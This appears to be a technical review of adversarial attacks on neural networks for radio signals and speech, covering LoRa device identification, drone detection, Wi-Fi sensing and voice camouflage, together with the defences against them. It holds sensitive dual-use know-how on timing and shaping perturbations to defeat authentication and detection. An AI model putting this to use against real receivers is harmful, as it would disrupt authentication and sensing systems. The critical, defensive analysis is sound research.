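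Not knowing the exact input weakened the attack more against the convolutional network. A universal perturbation fooled it on 83.8% of packets at a PSR of −16 dB. A perturbation computed by repeated gradient steps from the exact input fooled it on 94.8% at −30 dB, which is a twenty-fifth of the power.

Ma and colleagues also report that a single gradient step reached 87.2% on this network at −54 dB, which would widen the gap to 38 dB, or more than 6,000 times the power. This figure is doubtful because they also report 96.2% for repeated steps at that power, which is higher than the rate at −30 dB, although they write that success increases with power.

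### The plateau at 90%

As the power rises, the success rate of the universal perturbation levels off at 90%. This matches the ceiling derived earlier for a linear classifier with ten classes, and Ma and colleagues give the same reason, which is that at high power the network attributes every packet to one device.

Choosing at random among several universal perturbations would not help, because if each one fools the network on 90% of packets, so does a random choice among them. It would only spread the correctly labelled packets over more devices.

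Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, classified only two legitimate devices. The 50% ceiling for two devices does not apply to their attack, because the attack computes a gradient for each input of 32 I/Q pairs.

The plateau also makes surrogate models hard to compare, because nearly every pair reached 90% when Ma and colleagues computed perturbations on one recurrent network and used them against another. Results against the convolutional network varied more. Perturbations from a GRU surrogate fooled it on 86.8% of packets, but those from another convolutional network with two fewer layers fooled it on only 52.3%. This is evidence against their conclusion that perturbations transfer best between networks of the same general type.

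They also conclude that a universal perturbation could probably impersonate any device, but their universal attack was untargeted. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) distinguishes misclassification, which disrupts the authentication of legitimate devices, from impersonation, which requires the attacker's own transmissions to pass as those of a specific device.

### Starting after the packet has begun

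A LoRa packet lasts much longer than a modulation classifier's window. At the settings Ma and colleagues used, a bandwidth of 125 kHz and a spreading factor of 7, each preamble lasts 2⁷/125,000 seconds, or 1.024 ms, and all eight last 8.2 ms. This gives the attacker time to react:

1. Listen until a packet starts, and use the first two preambles to synchronise with it, as a legitimate receiver would.
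2. Switch from receiving to transmitting. The experiment allows a further delay of up to 1 ms for processing and for the longer path through the attacker. Since radio waves travel 300 km in 1 ms, nearly all of this is processing time.
3. Send the perturbation during the remaining preambles.

Ma and colleagues simulated this attack and compared it with three others:

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Share of the preambles covered |
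|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The whole perturbation, exactly in place | 100% |
| Late | The perturbation, starting after two preambles and the delay | 63% to 75% |
| Unsynchronised | The perturbation continuously, without regard to where the packet starts | 100%, but usually out of place |
| Noise | Gaussian noise continuously | 100% |

The perturbations came from surrogate networks, and the results for the late and unsynchronised attacks are averages over ten runs. The aligned perturbation did best, followed by the late one and then the unsynchronised one. The success rates appear only as curves, and the discussion of them does not cover whether the unsynchronised attack did better than noise, or by how much.

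With more power, the late attack came close to the aligned one. A first-order estimate gives a similar result. If every preamble contributes equally to the loss, the late perturbation keeps 63% to 75% of the gain and needs 1.8 to 2.5 times the power (2.5 to 4 dB) to recover the rest.

Ma and colleagues attribute the late attack's reduced effectiveness to the missing start of the perturbation. This can be the whole explanation only if the attacker knows their own delay and skips the corresponding part of the signal, so that the rest arrives in the right place. If the delay varied unpredictably by up to 1 ms, the perturbation could be misaligned by almost a whole preamble, and synchronising would have helped the attacker little.

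### Why timing might matter more here

In Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment, a random circular shift hardly weakened a universal perturbation. Sending a perturbation continuously without synchronisation has much the same effect as a circular shift, but here it worked less well than a perturbation that missed at least a quarter of the input, so position mattered more than coverage. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

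The most likely explanation is that the LoRa receiver aligns every packet before classifying it, so each moment of the preamble always falls in the same column of the spectrogram. The earlier argument for shift tolerance depends on a signal being equally likely to appear at any shift, which is not true here. An algorithm that computes one perturbation for all packets can exploit these fixed positions, but the perturbation then works only in those positions.

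The spectrogram could also contribute. Because the preamble's frequency keeps changing, a shifted perturbation may disturb a frequency that the preamble has already left or not yet reached. Sadeghi and Larsson also used a different algorithm, which relies on principal components.

An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by shifting the perturbation by the length of one preamble, then by half that length. Because the preambles are identical, if only the position within a preamble matters, the full shift should weaken the attack a little and the half shift should weaken it a lot. The experimenter could also train the victim on packets with random starting points and test whether universal perturbations made for the new network lose less of their effect when shifted.

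Misalignment also weakened attacks on networks that process ultra-wideband radar. When *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) applied random time shifts to the perturbations, weak ones lost all their effect, and at a noise budget of 0.05 the attack became 36% less efficient.

*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, in which the attacker also tampers with the training data so that the model responds to a trigger signal. When the trigger arrived at a different offset from the one in training, the attack's success rate fell to nearly the 10% expected from random guessing. A network can therefore learn to respond to a signal only at a particular position.

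### The claim of almost no prior knowledge

In their last experiment, Ma and colleagues combined the difficulties. The attacker trained surrogate networks on the first group of devices and started late, while the victim had to identify the ten devices of the second group. At a PSR of −18 dB, a perturbation computed on a GRU made the victim's convolutional network mislabel 81.7% of packets, compared with less than 1% for noise. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for the same combination without explaining the difference, which is too small to matter.

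The result is close to the 83.8% that an aligned perturbation achieved on the first group with full knowledge of the network and 2 dB more power. The missing knowledge may still have made the attack less effective, because the network trained on the second group may be easier to fool. Measuring this effect would require running the fully informed attack on the second group as well.

The abstract describes this attacker as having almost no prior knowledge of the victim's system. But the attacker still knows or has a good deal:

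- The preamble, which is the same in every packet.
- The radio settings and the victim's signal processing. The surrogate networks take the same kind of spectrogram as the victim's.
- Similar hardware. All devices in the second group are LoPy4 boards, and so are half of the attacker's own.
- Recordings made with the same model of receiver.

The attacker does not know the victim's network, the individual flaws of its devices, the noise, or when the packet starts. In a separate test, perturbations computed from August and September recordings worked about as well on packets recorded in late December and early January. This is not surprising, since so much of the input is fixed.

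A public preamble also weakens the reason Ma and colleagues give for excluding input-specific methods from the limited-knowledge tests. An attacker could average many recorded preambles, compute an input-specific perturbation for the average, and send it with every packet. If this worked as well as the universal algorithm, the success of the universal perturbation would mostly reflect how similar LoRa packets are.

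The late attacker receives the first two preambles of the packet it is attacking. These carry the transmitting device's flaws, although they reach the attacker through a different channel. An attacker with recordings of the victim's devices could use these preambles to recognise the favoured device, switch to a second perturbation for it and exceed the 90% ceiling. It would have about a millisecond to recognise the device and switch.

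### Adding pictures instead of signals

Ma and colleagues describe adding the perturbation to the finished spectrogram as the worst case for the victim. In a real attack, the attacker's radio signal would combine with the original signal before the receiver computes the spectrogram, so the result would be different.

If the packet has amplitude 1 and the perturbation 0.1 at one frequency and moment, a PSR of −20 dB, their combined power is between 0.81 and 1.21, depending on their relative phase. Adding their power spectrograms always gives 1.01. In a real attack, the phase would determine whether the perturbation makes that point of the spectrogram brighter or darker, and an attacker who synchronises only to the start of the packet does not control the phase. There may also be no radio signal that produces the computed change to the spectrogram.

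*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) makes a similar choice for Wi-Fi and perturbs the network's input directly. Receivers adjust their gain and synchronise to the signal before it reaches the network, and these steps are hard to include in a gradient calculation. The paper calls the result a strict upper bound on the disruption. This is reasonable for the network alone, but a transmitted perturbation could also disturb the receiver's synchronisation, which a digital test does not measure.

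### Timing errors in real transmissions

*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used real radios to test perturbations against a modulation classifier. One radio broadcast a perturbation that did not depend on the input, and another sent the legitimate signals, with a random delay between the two. The attack was only moderately less effective than when a single device sent both. A separate device also has a separate channel to the receiver, so timing may account for only part of the drop in effectiveness.

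Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked networks that search spectrograms for the signals of particular drones. Their attacker wants the detector to miss one type of drone and still find the others. They computed the perturbation as a radio signal that could be transmitted unchanged, and included the conversion to a spectrogram in the gradient calculation. The perturbation lasts about half a millisecond and repeats in a loop. At each training step, they shifted it circularly by a random amount so that it would work without synchronisation.

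They tested five detectors with the drone 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiver. Without the attack, the detectors missed at most 9.6% of the target drone's signals. With it, three detectors missed at least 99.5% at every distance. A fourth did the same at 5 and 7 metres but missed only 71.5% at 3 metres. The fifth missed between 87.5% and 90.7%. The five detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals, so the attack did not simply overload the receiver.

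The results show that an attacker can succeed without controlling the timing, at least in an office with idle drones that stay on a known channel. Gazit and colleagues did not compare the looped signal with an aligned one, so how much the attacker loses by not controlling the timing remains unknown. They also report no physical test with ordinary noise in the drone's channel, although noise had a negligible effect in their digital tests.

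Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, used a known preamble differently, to interfere with activity recognition. A person's movement changes the Wi-Fi channel, so a device can recognise the activity from a series of channel estimates, which it makes by comparing the received preamble with the known original. To protect the person's privacy, the router adds a perturbation to the preamble that falsifies these estimates. The router has no information about when the device's input window begins, how long it is or how often the device samples the channel.

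The router's operator first computes perturbations for whole windows on a surrogate network. A second network is then trained to imitate them using only the most recent channel estimates, so it needs no information about the device's window. In a real-time test with software-defined radios, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time at a PSR of −4 dB, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived.

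"Zero-knowledge" in the title refers to the device's recognition system. The router knows the preamble, and the channel is the same in both directions. It can therefore measure nearly the same channel values as the device if the two exchange packets often enough, about every 20 ms at 5 GHz. The router also needs earlier recordings of the activities it wants to hide. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues withhold the device's network and the boundaries of its input window from the router, but the router still has a close copy of the data in that window.

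## Unpredictable perturbations and the defender who subtracts them

An attacker who sends the same perturbation every time does not need the victim's input, but the receiver can learn the perturbation and remove it. Transmitters regularly send pilots, signals that the receiver knows in advance and uses to measure the channel. If the receiver subtracts the pilot from what arrives, only the perturbation and some noise remain. In simulations by Bahramali and colleagues, the receiver averages these remainders over 10,000 pilots, which cuts the noise power by a factor of 10,000 and leaves a nearly perfect copy of the perturbation. The receiver then subtracts this copy from later signals.

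The defence worked well against a single universal perturbation. A modulation classifier that was 69% accurate without an attack still reached 67%.

Averaging works only if the perturbation arrives with the same phase each time. Bahramali and colleagues assume the attacker's phase is random, but if the phase changed from pilot to pilot, the copies would cancel in the average. The defence succeeded, which suggests that the phase was stable while the receiver collected its pilots.

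A receiver could cope with a changing phase by using the attacker's principal-component method. It would treat each remainder as a vector of complex numbers and multiply it by its own conjugate transpose, which cancels any phase common to all its entries. The leading eigenvector of the average product is the perturbation, up to an unknown phase. The receiver can then delete the part of each signal that lies along that vector or its 90-degree rotation. In a window of 256 numbers, this removes two dimensions, which contain less than 1% of the energy of a signal spread evenly over all 256.

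### A generator of perturbations

Bahramali and colleagues replaced the single perturbation with a neural network, the generator G, which turns random numbers z into a perturbation G(z). The attacker draws a new z for every transmission. To train G, they maximise the average over many z and many sample signals y of

L( f(y + M(G(z))), f(y) ) + αR(G(z))

Here f is the victim's model and L measures how far its output moves from the output it gives without an attack, so the attacker's samples need no labels. The other terms and steps represent the limits on a radio attacker:

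- M scales the perturbation down if its power exceeds the limit.
- R rewards perturbations that a discriminator network cannot tell from Gaussian noise, as in Sinha and Soysal's attack. The weight α sets how much this matters.
- A further term rewards distance between perturbations generated one after the other.
- Each training step rotates the perturbation by a random phase.

The training includes no time offset, so the attacker must still start each perturbation at the right sample. The random phase severely handicaps the attacker, because the first-order gain of any perturbation averages to zero over all phases. A successful perturbation must therefore exploit curvature or cause errors on different signals at different phases.

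The distance term does not guarantee variety. Two perturbations of power P whose directions have cosine c are at a squared distance of 2P(1 − c), which is largest when one is the negative of the other. A generator that produced only δ and −δ would score perfectly and defeat a receiver that averages, but the eigenvector method would find both at once because they lie on the same line. The attacker's protection comes from the number of dimensions that the perturbations span.

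Spreading a perturbation over more dimensions makes it less predictable but also less effective. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the gradient matrix S from the principal-component method, a perturbation spread evenly over the first m eigenvectors has an average squared cosine of (λ₁ + … + λ_m)/m, which falls as m grows unless the eigenvalues are equal.

### Three simulated systems

Bahramali and colleagues attacked three kinds of receiver in simulation:

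- An autoencoder, in which one network encodes four bits as seven I/Q pairs and another decodes them.
- The modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked, at an SNR of 10 dB.
- A network that recovers bits from OFDM signals. OFDM, which Wi-Fi and 4G use, spreads data over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers.

Without a defence, the generator did better than a single universal perturbation against the autoencoder, slightly better against the OFDM receiver, and about equally well against the modulation classifier. Attacks built using substitute models were slightly weaker, although the attacker's training data still came from the same distribution as the victim's.

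They tested resemblance to noise only on the autoencoder, at a PSR of −6 dB. Without the noise term, the discriminator's F1 score, which combines missed perturbations and false alarms, was 0.99. With α = 50 it fell to 0.61 and the attack weakened slightly. With α = 500 it fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but the attack weakened much more.

A perturbation that looks like noise still adds power to the received signal. At a PSR of −6 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, the perturbation has 2.5 times the noise power, so the receiver measures a noise level 5.5 dB higher than usual. A receiver that knows its normal noise level could detect this increase without examining the shape of the signal.

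### What the defender knew

Against the generator, Bahramali and colleagues tried subtraction with three defenders, who all knew the attacker's power limit:

| Defender | Further knowledge | What it subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Its own pilots | The average remainder of 10,000 pilots | Weakened the attack until training included the distance term |
| Structure-aware | The generator's architecture and training data | The output of a generator it trained itself | Made the attack stronger |
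| Model-aware | The generator's architecture and parameters | The output of the attacker's own generator | Removed the attack's effect |

The structure-aware defender fails because subtracting an inaccurate estimate of the perturbation can add more power than it removes. Suppose the estimate has the same power as the true perturbation, and the cosine between the two is c. Subtracting the estimate leaves 2(1 − c) times the original power, so it helps only if c is above one half, and an unrelated estimate doubles the power. A defender who is unsure of the estimate should therefore subtract less of it. Scaling the estimate by c before subtracting leaves 1 − c² times the original power, which is never more than the original.

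Bahramali and colleagues consider the model-aware defender unrealistic. To subtract the right signal, this defender would also need z and the phase, which they do not list among the things it knows. If it succeeded without z, the generator's perturbations must have been very similar to each other.

They also tested adversarial training, in which the defender adds perturbed signals to the victim's training data. Against the single perturbation, the defender trained on an estimate of it made from the pilots. Against the generator, a structure-aware defender trained on perturbations from its own copy of the generator. At a PSR of −6 dB, the generator still raised the autoencoder's block error rate by four orders of magnitude, while the single perturbation had no effect. For the OFDM receiver, the generator raised the bit error rate ninefold, while the single perturbation had a negligible effect.

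### An attack on images, video, speech and text

Chang and colleagues argue that Bahramali and colleagues made the attacker's task too easy by targeting a system that sends only one simple kind of message. Magmaw, the attack by Chang and colleagues, targets networks that turn images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols and back. They presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025.

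Besides the type of data, the attacker does not know the victim's network, the modulation, the share of the channel each message occupies, or which subcarrier carries which symbol. It also does not know the channel between the victims, and it is not synchronised with them. It does know that the victims use autoencoders and OFDM, and which coding rates the standard allows.

The attacker knows a lot about its own channel to the receiver. Chang and colleagues moved the attacker's antenna around, recorded 2,000 channels, and trained on the recordings. A real attacker would have to collect similar data from the receiver's own transmissions, such as the beacons that Wi-Fi devices broadcast.

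Each training step simulates a different situation:

1. Choose a type of data, a modulation, a coding rate and the two channels at random, and run the matching surrogate network.
2. Generate a perturbation from random numbers and repeat it until it covers the longest message the standard allows.
3. Shuffle its symbols among the subcarriers, so that the attack does not depend on their order.
4. Scale it to the permitted power and rotate each subcarrier's phase to imitate errors of timing and phase.
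5. Adjust the generator to increase the receiver's errors, to make different random inputs give different perturbations, and to fool a discriminator.

Unlike the discriminator of Bahramali and colleagues, this one compares whole received signals with and without the perturbation.

In the indoor radio tests, the attack degraded all four types of data. It reduced received video quality by up to 8.3 dB, slightly more than for images. The video decoder builds each frame from earlier ones, so errors carry over. For speech, the mean squared error was up to 3.9 times as high as under the simpler attacks that Chang and colleagues ran for comparison. For text, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original sentence and is 1 for a perfect match, fell as low as 0.34.

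A plain universal perturbation lowered image quality by up to 5.7 dB less than Magmaw. One trained to tolerate timing and phase errors fell short of Magmaw by up to 4.9 dB. If both gaps were measured at the same power, this tolerance added only 0.8 dB, and most of Magmaw's advantage came from training on many data types and radio settings. A perturbation trained on the simple messages used by Bahramali and colleagues did about as badly as random noise. An attack that doesn't need the exact input can therefore still fail if it was trained on the wrong kind of data.

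### Magmaw against its defences

In most of Chang and colleagues' tests, the defender knew the architecture of the attacker's generator, the attack method and the distribution of the attacker's channel, but not the generator's parameters. Adversarial training made the victim networks worse at recovering unperturbed data and did not stop the attack. Subtracting the output of the defender's own generator reduced the quality of received data further, as it had for Bahramali and colleagues.

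A detector trained to recognise perturbed signals also did poorly. Even after Chang and colleagues trained it further on signals from the attack, it scored a perturbed signal higher than a clean one only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The detector caught about 75% of perturbed signals when they left the discriminator out of the attacker's training, so Magmaw's success here depends on the attacker having prepared for a detector. Jiang and colleagues also design their 2026 attack on wireless autoencoders to be undetectable.

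Chang and colleagues gave one defender full knowledge of the attack, including the generator's parameters, the attacker's channel and the exact offsets in time and frequency. This defender neutralised the attack completely, but without the offsets it reduced the attack's effect by at most 21%.

Phase and timing errors, which usually weaken an attack, therefore protect the attacker here. A phase error of φ sets c in the subtraction formula to cos φ. To remove 90% of the perturbation's power, the defender has to know the phase within 18 degrees, and beyond 60 degrees subtraction increases that power. Chang and colleagues write that the receiver would have to coordinate with the attacker to learn the offsets. But a receiver that knows the waveform could estimate them from its pilots, much as it measures a legitimate transmitter's channel, so the 21% may understate what a well-informed defender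 could do.

### Randomised smoothing

A receiver can also leave the perturbation in place and add its own noise. In randomised smoothing, it makes k copies of the received signal, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. If the votes are too close, it gives no answer. The designer also adds such noise during training so that the network can classify noisy signals.

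Let p be the probability that the network outputs class A when the noise in each number has standard deviation σ. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. It does the most damage if the region where the network outputs A has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even then, the probability of A after the shift is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half, so A keeps winning, as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The guarantee holds for every perturbation below this length, whatever the attacker knows, but it does not show that A is the correct class. The receiver also has to estimate p from its votes. Even if ten out of ten agree, it can be 95% confident only that p is above 0.74, which guarantees a length of 0.65σ.

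For a modulation classifier, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. If p is 0.99, it covers perturbations up to 2.33σ long, while the added noise has a length of about 16σ in 256 dimensions, so a covered perturbation has at most 2% of the noise's power. To guarantee an answer against a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB, the receiver would have to add noise with almost five times the signal's power.

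Smoothing could still help in practice without a guarantee. Kim and colleagues used it against a single universal perturbation, and Bahramali and colleagues tried it against their generator, with a 95% confidence test that decides whether the receiver answers. The last column below multiplies the share of signals answered by the accuracy on those signals:

| Copies (k) | Noise (σ) | Signals answered | Accuracy on these | Correct answers among all signals |
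|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 53% | 16% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 30% | 88% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 47% | 82% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 32% | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 50% | 90% | 45% |

For ten copies and σ = 0.01, they report the same digits for the accuracy and the share of signals answered, so one of the two is probably a misprint. In the best case, the receiver identified 45% of all signals correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary classifier without an attack. The receiver answered more signals with 20 copies because the test then requires a smaller proportion of the votes to agree. If the votes fall on only two classes, 15 of 20 must agree, compared with nine of ten.

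### Training against a shared perturbation

Adversarial training usually assumes an attacker who knows every input. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, assume a weaker attacker who has to use one perturbation for many inputs. They compare three kinds of average loss for a network:

- ρ_exp, the loss without an attack.
- ρ_uni, the highest average loss that any single permitted perturbation can cause.
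- ρ_adv, the average loss when every input gets its own worst perturbation.

The attacker behind ρ_adv may choose the same perturbation every time, and the one behind ρ_uni may choose zero, so

ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv

This ordering explains why a designer who assumes a weaker attacker can lose less accuracy. Every network that keeps ρ_adv below some limit also keeps ρ_uni below it, but the reverse is not true. A designer who only has to limit ρ_uni can therefore choose from more networks, and the most accurate of them is at least as accurate as the most accurate network that limits ρ_adv.

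The two-class linear classifier shows where the extra accuracy may come from. An attacker who knows the class can push every input towards the boundary, which is a reason to ignore any feature that is easy to change. A fixed perturbation pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so the network can still use such a feature.

Finding the worst universal perturbation at every training step would take too long. Mummadi and colleagues instead split each batch of training images into small groups, which they call heaps, of s images each. They compute one perturbation per heap by repeated gradient steps on the heap's average loss. Training then minimises

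w ρ_heap + (1 − w) ρ_exp

where ρ_heap is the loss under the shared perturbations and w is the weight on robustness. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger heaps bring ρ_heap closer to ρ_uni from above, at the same computing cost. They also cap each image's loss, because otherwise the shared perturbation could raise the average by causing a few very confident errors and leave the other images correctly classified.

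The perturbations are new at every step and always fit the current network. Earlier defences trained networks against a stored or slowly changing set of universal perturbations and improved robustness only slightly, probably because the networks adapted to that set. The defenders who trained against their own copy of a perturbation generator may have had the same problem.

On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, the original network was 93% accurate. A universal perturbation had to change pixels by up to 14.9, on a scale from 0 to 255, to make the network misclassify 75% of images. Shared training with heaps of 64 raised this threshold to 22.7 without losing accuracy, and to 44.1 if the designer accepted 90% accuracy. At equal accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave a threshold about 5 lower. These figures are the smallest successful perturbations that Mummadi and colleagues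 found, so a better attack might succeed with a smaller one.

### If the attacker learns the input

Subtraction works only if the attacker does not know the input, whereas the guarantee of randomised smoothing holds either way and ordinary adversarial training already assumes an attacker who knows it. An attacker who has the input can compute a new perturbation for each signal, and the defender then learns nothing from the pilots about the perturbation on the data. Even an attacker who knows only when the pilots arrive could defeat subtraction by staying silent during them and sending a fixed perturbation the rest of the time.

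Shared training loses part of its benefit. Mummadi and colleagues measured this on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel and the attacker wants it to output the labels of a different, chosen scene. The two defended networks were about equally accurate on unperturbed images. The table gives the largest change per pixel that the attacker needed:

| Training | Attacker knows the image | One perturbation for all images |
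|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 | 20 |
| Adversarial | 11 | 63 |
| Shared adversarial | 6 | 112 |

Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attacker can do to an image. An attacker who knows the image can erase its edges as well as add new patterns, while a universal perturbation can only add patterns. Shared training mainly teaches the network to resist added patterns.

A designer who chooses shared training must therefore be confident that the attacker will not learn the input. That would be a poor assumption for a network that identifies LoRa devices by their preambles, since every packet starts with the same publicly known signal.

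## Speech that has not been spoken yet

An attacker can prepare for a LoRa preamble months in advance because it is public, but live speech does not exist until someone says it. To disturb a word, the attacker has to play a sound while the person is saying it. The two sounds add in the air, and the speech recogniser (the model that turns speech into text or commands) receives the sum through its microphone. The attacker may be hostile, or may be the speaker trying to stop a nearby device from transcribing a conversation.

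### Which words a delayed sound can reach

Suppose that the attacker has recorded the speech up to time t. Recording, computing and playing take a delay d, and the sound lasts for T. The sound then overlaps the speech from

t + d to t + d + T

The attacker cannot alter any speech before t + d. The start of the sound must work on speech that comes d after the attacker's recording ends, and the end of the sound must work on speech that comes d + T after the recording ends.

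In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) compute each sound from two seconds of speech and set d and T to half a second. Their system uses the first two seconds to compute a sound for the speech between 2.5 and 3 seconds. It then uses the speech between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds to compute the next sound, for 3 to 3.5 seconds, and so on. The first 2.5 seconds, a quarter of a ten-second recording, stay untouched, so a one-second command is over before the first sound plays. With a shorter T, the attacker doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but has to finish new sounds more often to avoid gaps.

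*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the same limit as a trade-off between observing and acting, because an attacker who waits to observe more of the input has less of it left to change.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that playing a sound also spoils the attacker's own recording. The attacker could subtract the sound from the recording, but would need to know how the room changed it between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

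### Choosing when to play a burst of noise

Gong and colleagues attacked a network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second recordings. Their attacker does not know the network's parameters but can query it without limit and see its confidence scores. During the attack, they know only the part of the command that the person has already spoken. If x₁ to xₙ are the samples of the recording and d is the delay in samples, the perturbation at sample t is

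r_t = G(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1})

and zero before the first result is ready. The attacker wants the least noticeable r for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x), where f is the victim's network.

It is hard to train G by trial and error, because only the end of the recording reveals whether the attack worked. Gong and colleagues instead trained G to imitate an "expert", an attack that has the whole recording. They also reduced the perturbation to five noise bursts of 0.01 seconds each at a fixed loudness, which leaves only the timing to decide:

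1. For each training recording, the expert searches for the five start times that most reduce the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. G receives the recording up to some moment and predicts the five times. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the expert's times, for every possible cut-off.
3. During the attack, G updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds and plays a burst once the predicted time has arrived or passed.

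At the highest amplitude, the expert changed the network's output on 90.5% of recordings, and G changed it on 43.5%. At most amplitudes, G's success rate was 30% to 50% of the expert's. G clearly outperformed random noise, though Gong and colleagues show the success rates for noise only as a curve. They mixed the bursts with the speech digitally, so the test does not include room effects.

Unheard speech may explain only a small part of the loss. The bursts missed the expert's times by 0.1135 seconds on average, but G's predictions were still wrong by 0.1091 seconds after it had received the whole recording. Most of the timing error therefore comes from poor imitation. The expert is hard to copy because its search is random and can give different times for the same recording. Squared error may add to the problem. If the expert chooses 0.2 seconds in half the cases and 0.6 seconds in the other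 half, and the speech so far does not distinguish them, the best prediction by this measure is 0.4 seconds, a time at which a burst may achieve nothing.

Before any speech arrives, G predicts similar times for every recording. An attacker could play the bursts at those times without listening. Gong and colleagues do not report how well this attack works, so their results do not show how much listening helps.

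### One sound for any offset

Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, do without listening. Their attacker knows the victim's model and has sample recordings, but does not know the particular recording or when it starts. They compute one half-second sound δ by minimising the average, over sample recordings x and random offsets τ, of

L( f(x + S_τ δ), y ) + α‖δ‖

Here S_τ delays the sound by τ, y is the label the attacker wants, and α weights the penalty on loudness. Another term keeps δ close to a recording of birdsong, which resembles a phone notification.

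Other attacks tolerate bad timing in different ways. *PhantomSound* (2023) averages the loss over several timing errors for an attacker who can only query the model, which multiplies the number of queries by the number of errors. *AudioFool* (2023) builds signals whose power spectrum stays constant over time, so they need no alignment.

Li and colleagues attacked the same kind of command network as Gong and colleagues, and a second network that tells ten speakers apart. They tested their sound at every offset in steps of a millisecond, and it produced the label they wanted in 96.8% of cases for commands and 96.9% for speakers. They give no success rates for plain noise or for an attack designed with the whole recording available, which would have allowed a comparison. The missing noise test matters less in a targeted attack, because even noise that always caused an error would produce the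 wanted label only about one time in nine if the errors were spread evenly.

"Any" offset here means any offset that kept the sound entirely inside the recording. The command recordings last one second and the sound lasts half a second, so the offset varied by only half a second and the sound always covered half of the recording.

Li and colleagues call their sound universal, but they computed a separate one for each pair of true and target labels, using only recordings of the true label. The attacker therefore has to know who is speaking or which command the person is about to give. It is often realistic to assume the attacker knows the speaker, but assuming the attacker knows the command contradicts their premise that the attacker cannot anticipate what the victim will say. A sound trained on all the commands together would be a fairer test of that premise.

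In a test with four people speaking live commands, the attack failed in three of 240 trials. It was less effective on DeepSpeech, a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences, where the effect of one sound usually faded after two or three words. A command network makes one decision from the whole recording, so a strong disturbance anywhere can determine the result, whereas a transcriber produces words throughout the recording and a short sound affects only some of them.

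### Forecasting the perturbation

Chiquier and colleagues wanted to protect conversations from eavesdropping devices, so their sound has to keep disturbing the recogniser for as long as someone speaks. They don't predict the coming words. Instead, they train a network G to turn recent speech directly into a perturbation for later speech, by maximising the average of

L( f(x_t + G(x_{t−T−d})), y_t )

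where x_t is the speech up to time t and y_t is its correct transcript. The input to G ends T + d earlier, and a limit on amplitude keeps its output quiet. Many different words can follow the same two seconds of speech, so G has to find a sound that harms recognition across all of them. This objective measures the damage to the recogniser itself, so G does not have to imitate an average of incompatible solutions.

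In the main test, the attacker knows DeepSpeech's parameters. The perturbation's amplitude is at most 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude, about as loud as a quiet air conditioner. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

| Sound added to the speech | Speech used to compute it | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
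| None | None | 11.3% |
| Noise with the same amplitude limit | None | 12.8% |
| Noise with 12.5 times that amplitude | None | 47.1% |
| Gradient attack on past speech, played later | Past | 20.5% |
| Forecast perturbation | Past | 80.2% |
| Gradient attack on the whole recording | Past and future | 100.9% |

The forecasting attack raised the error rate by 69 percentage points, about three quarters of the increase that an attacker with the whole recording achieved. The gradient attack on past speech raised it by only nine points, even though Chiquier and colleagues did not count the three seconds it took to compute. A perturbation made for one stretch of speech therefore has little effect on the next, even when the speaker is the same.

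They also played perturbations that G had computed for a different speaker. The error rate fell to 35.0%, so about a third of the increase remained even though these perturbations used no information about the current speech. A sound designed to be universal might do better than one computed for another speaker, but they did not compare G with such a sound.

When the network G was trained for no delay but its output was played late, the error rate fell, only partly because the output covered less of the speech. Networks trained for longer delays also caused fewer errors.

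The forecast raised the error rate of Wav2Vec2, a newer recogniser that G had not trained on, from 3.8% to 28.0%. Noise of the same amplitude had almost no effect. *VSMask* (2023) uses the same kind of forecasting to protect voices from cloning.

### What listening is worth

The first-order estimate from earlier sections shows what an attacker can gain by listening. Let g be the gradient of the recogniser's loss at the speech that the perturbation will meet. For an attacker who knows only the past, the best direction is again the mean gradient, now taken over everything that might follow. For a perturbation of length 1, the average gains are

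‖E[g]‖ ≤ E‖E[g | past]‖ ≤ E‖g‖

where E stands for an average. The first is the gain of a fixed universal sound, the second that of an ideal forecast, and the third that of an attacker who has the whole recording. The inequalities hold because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

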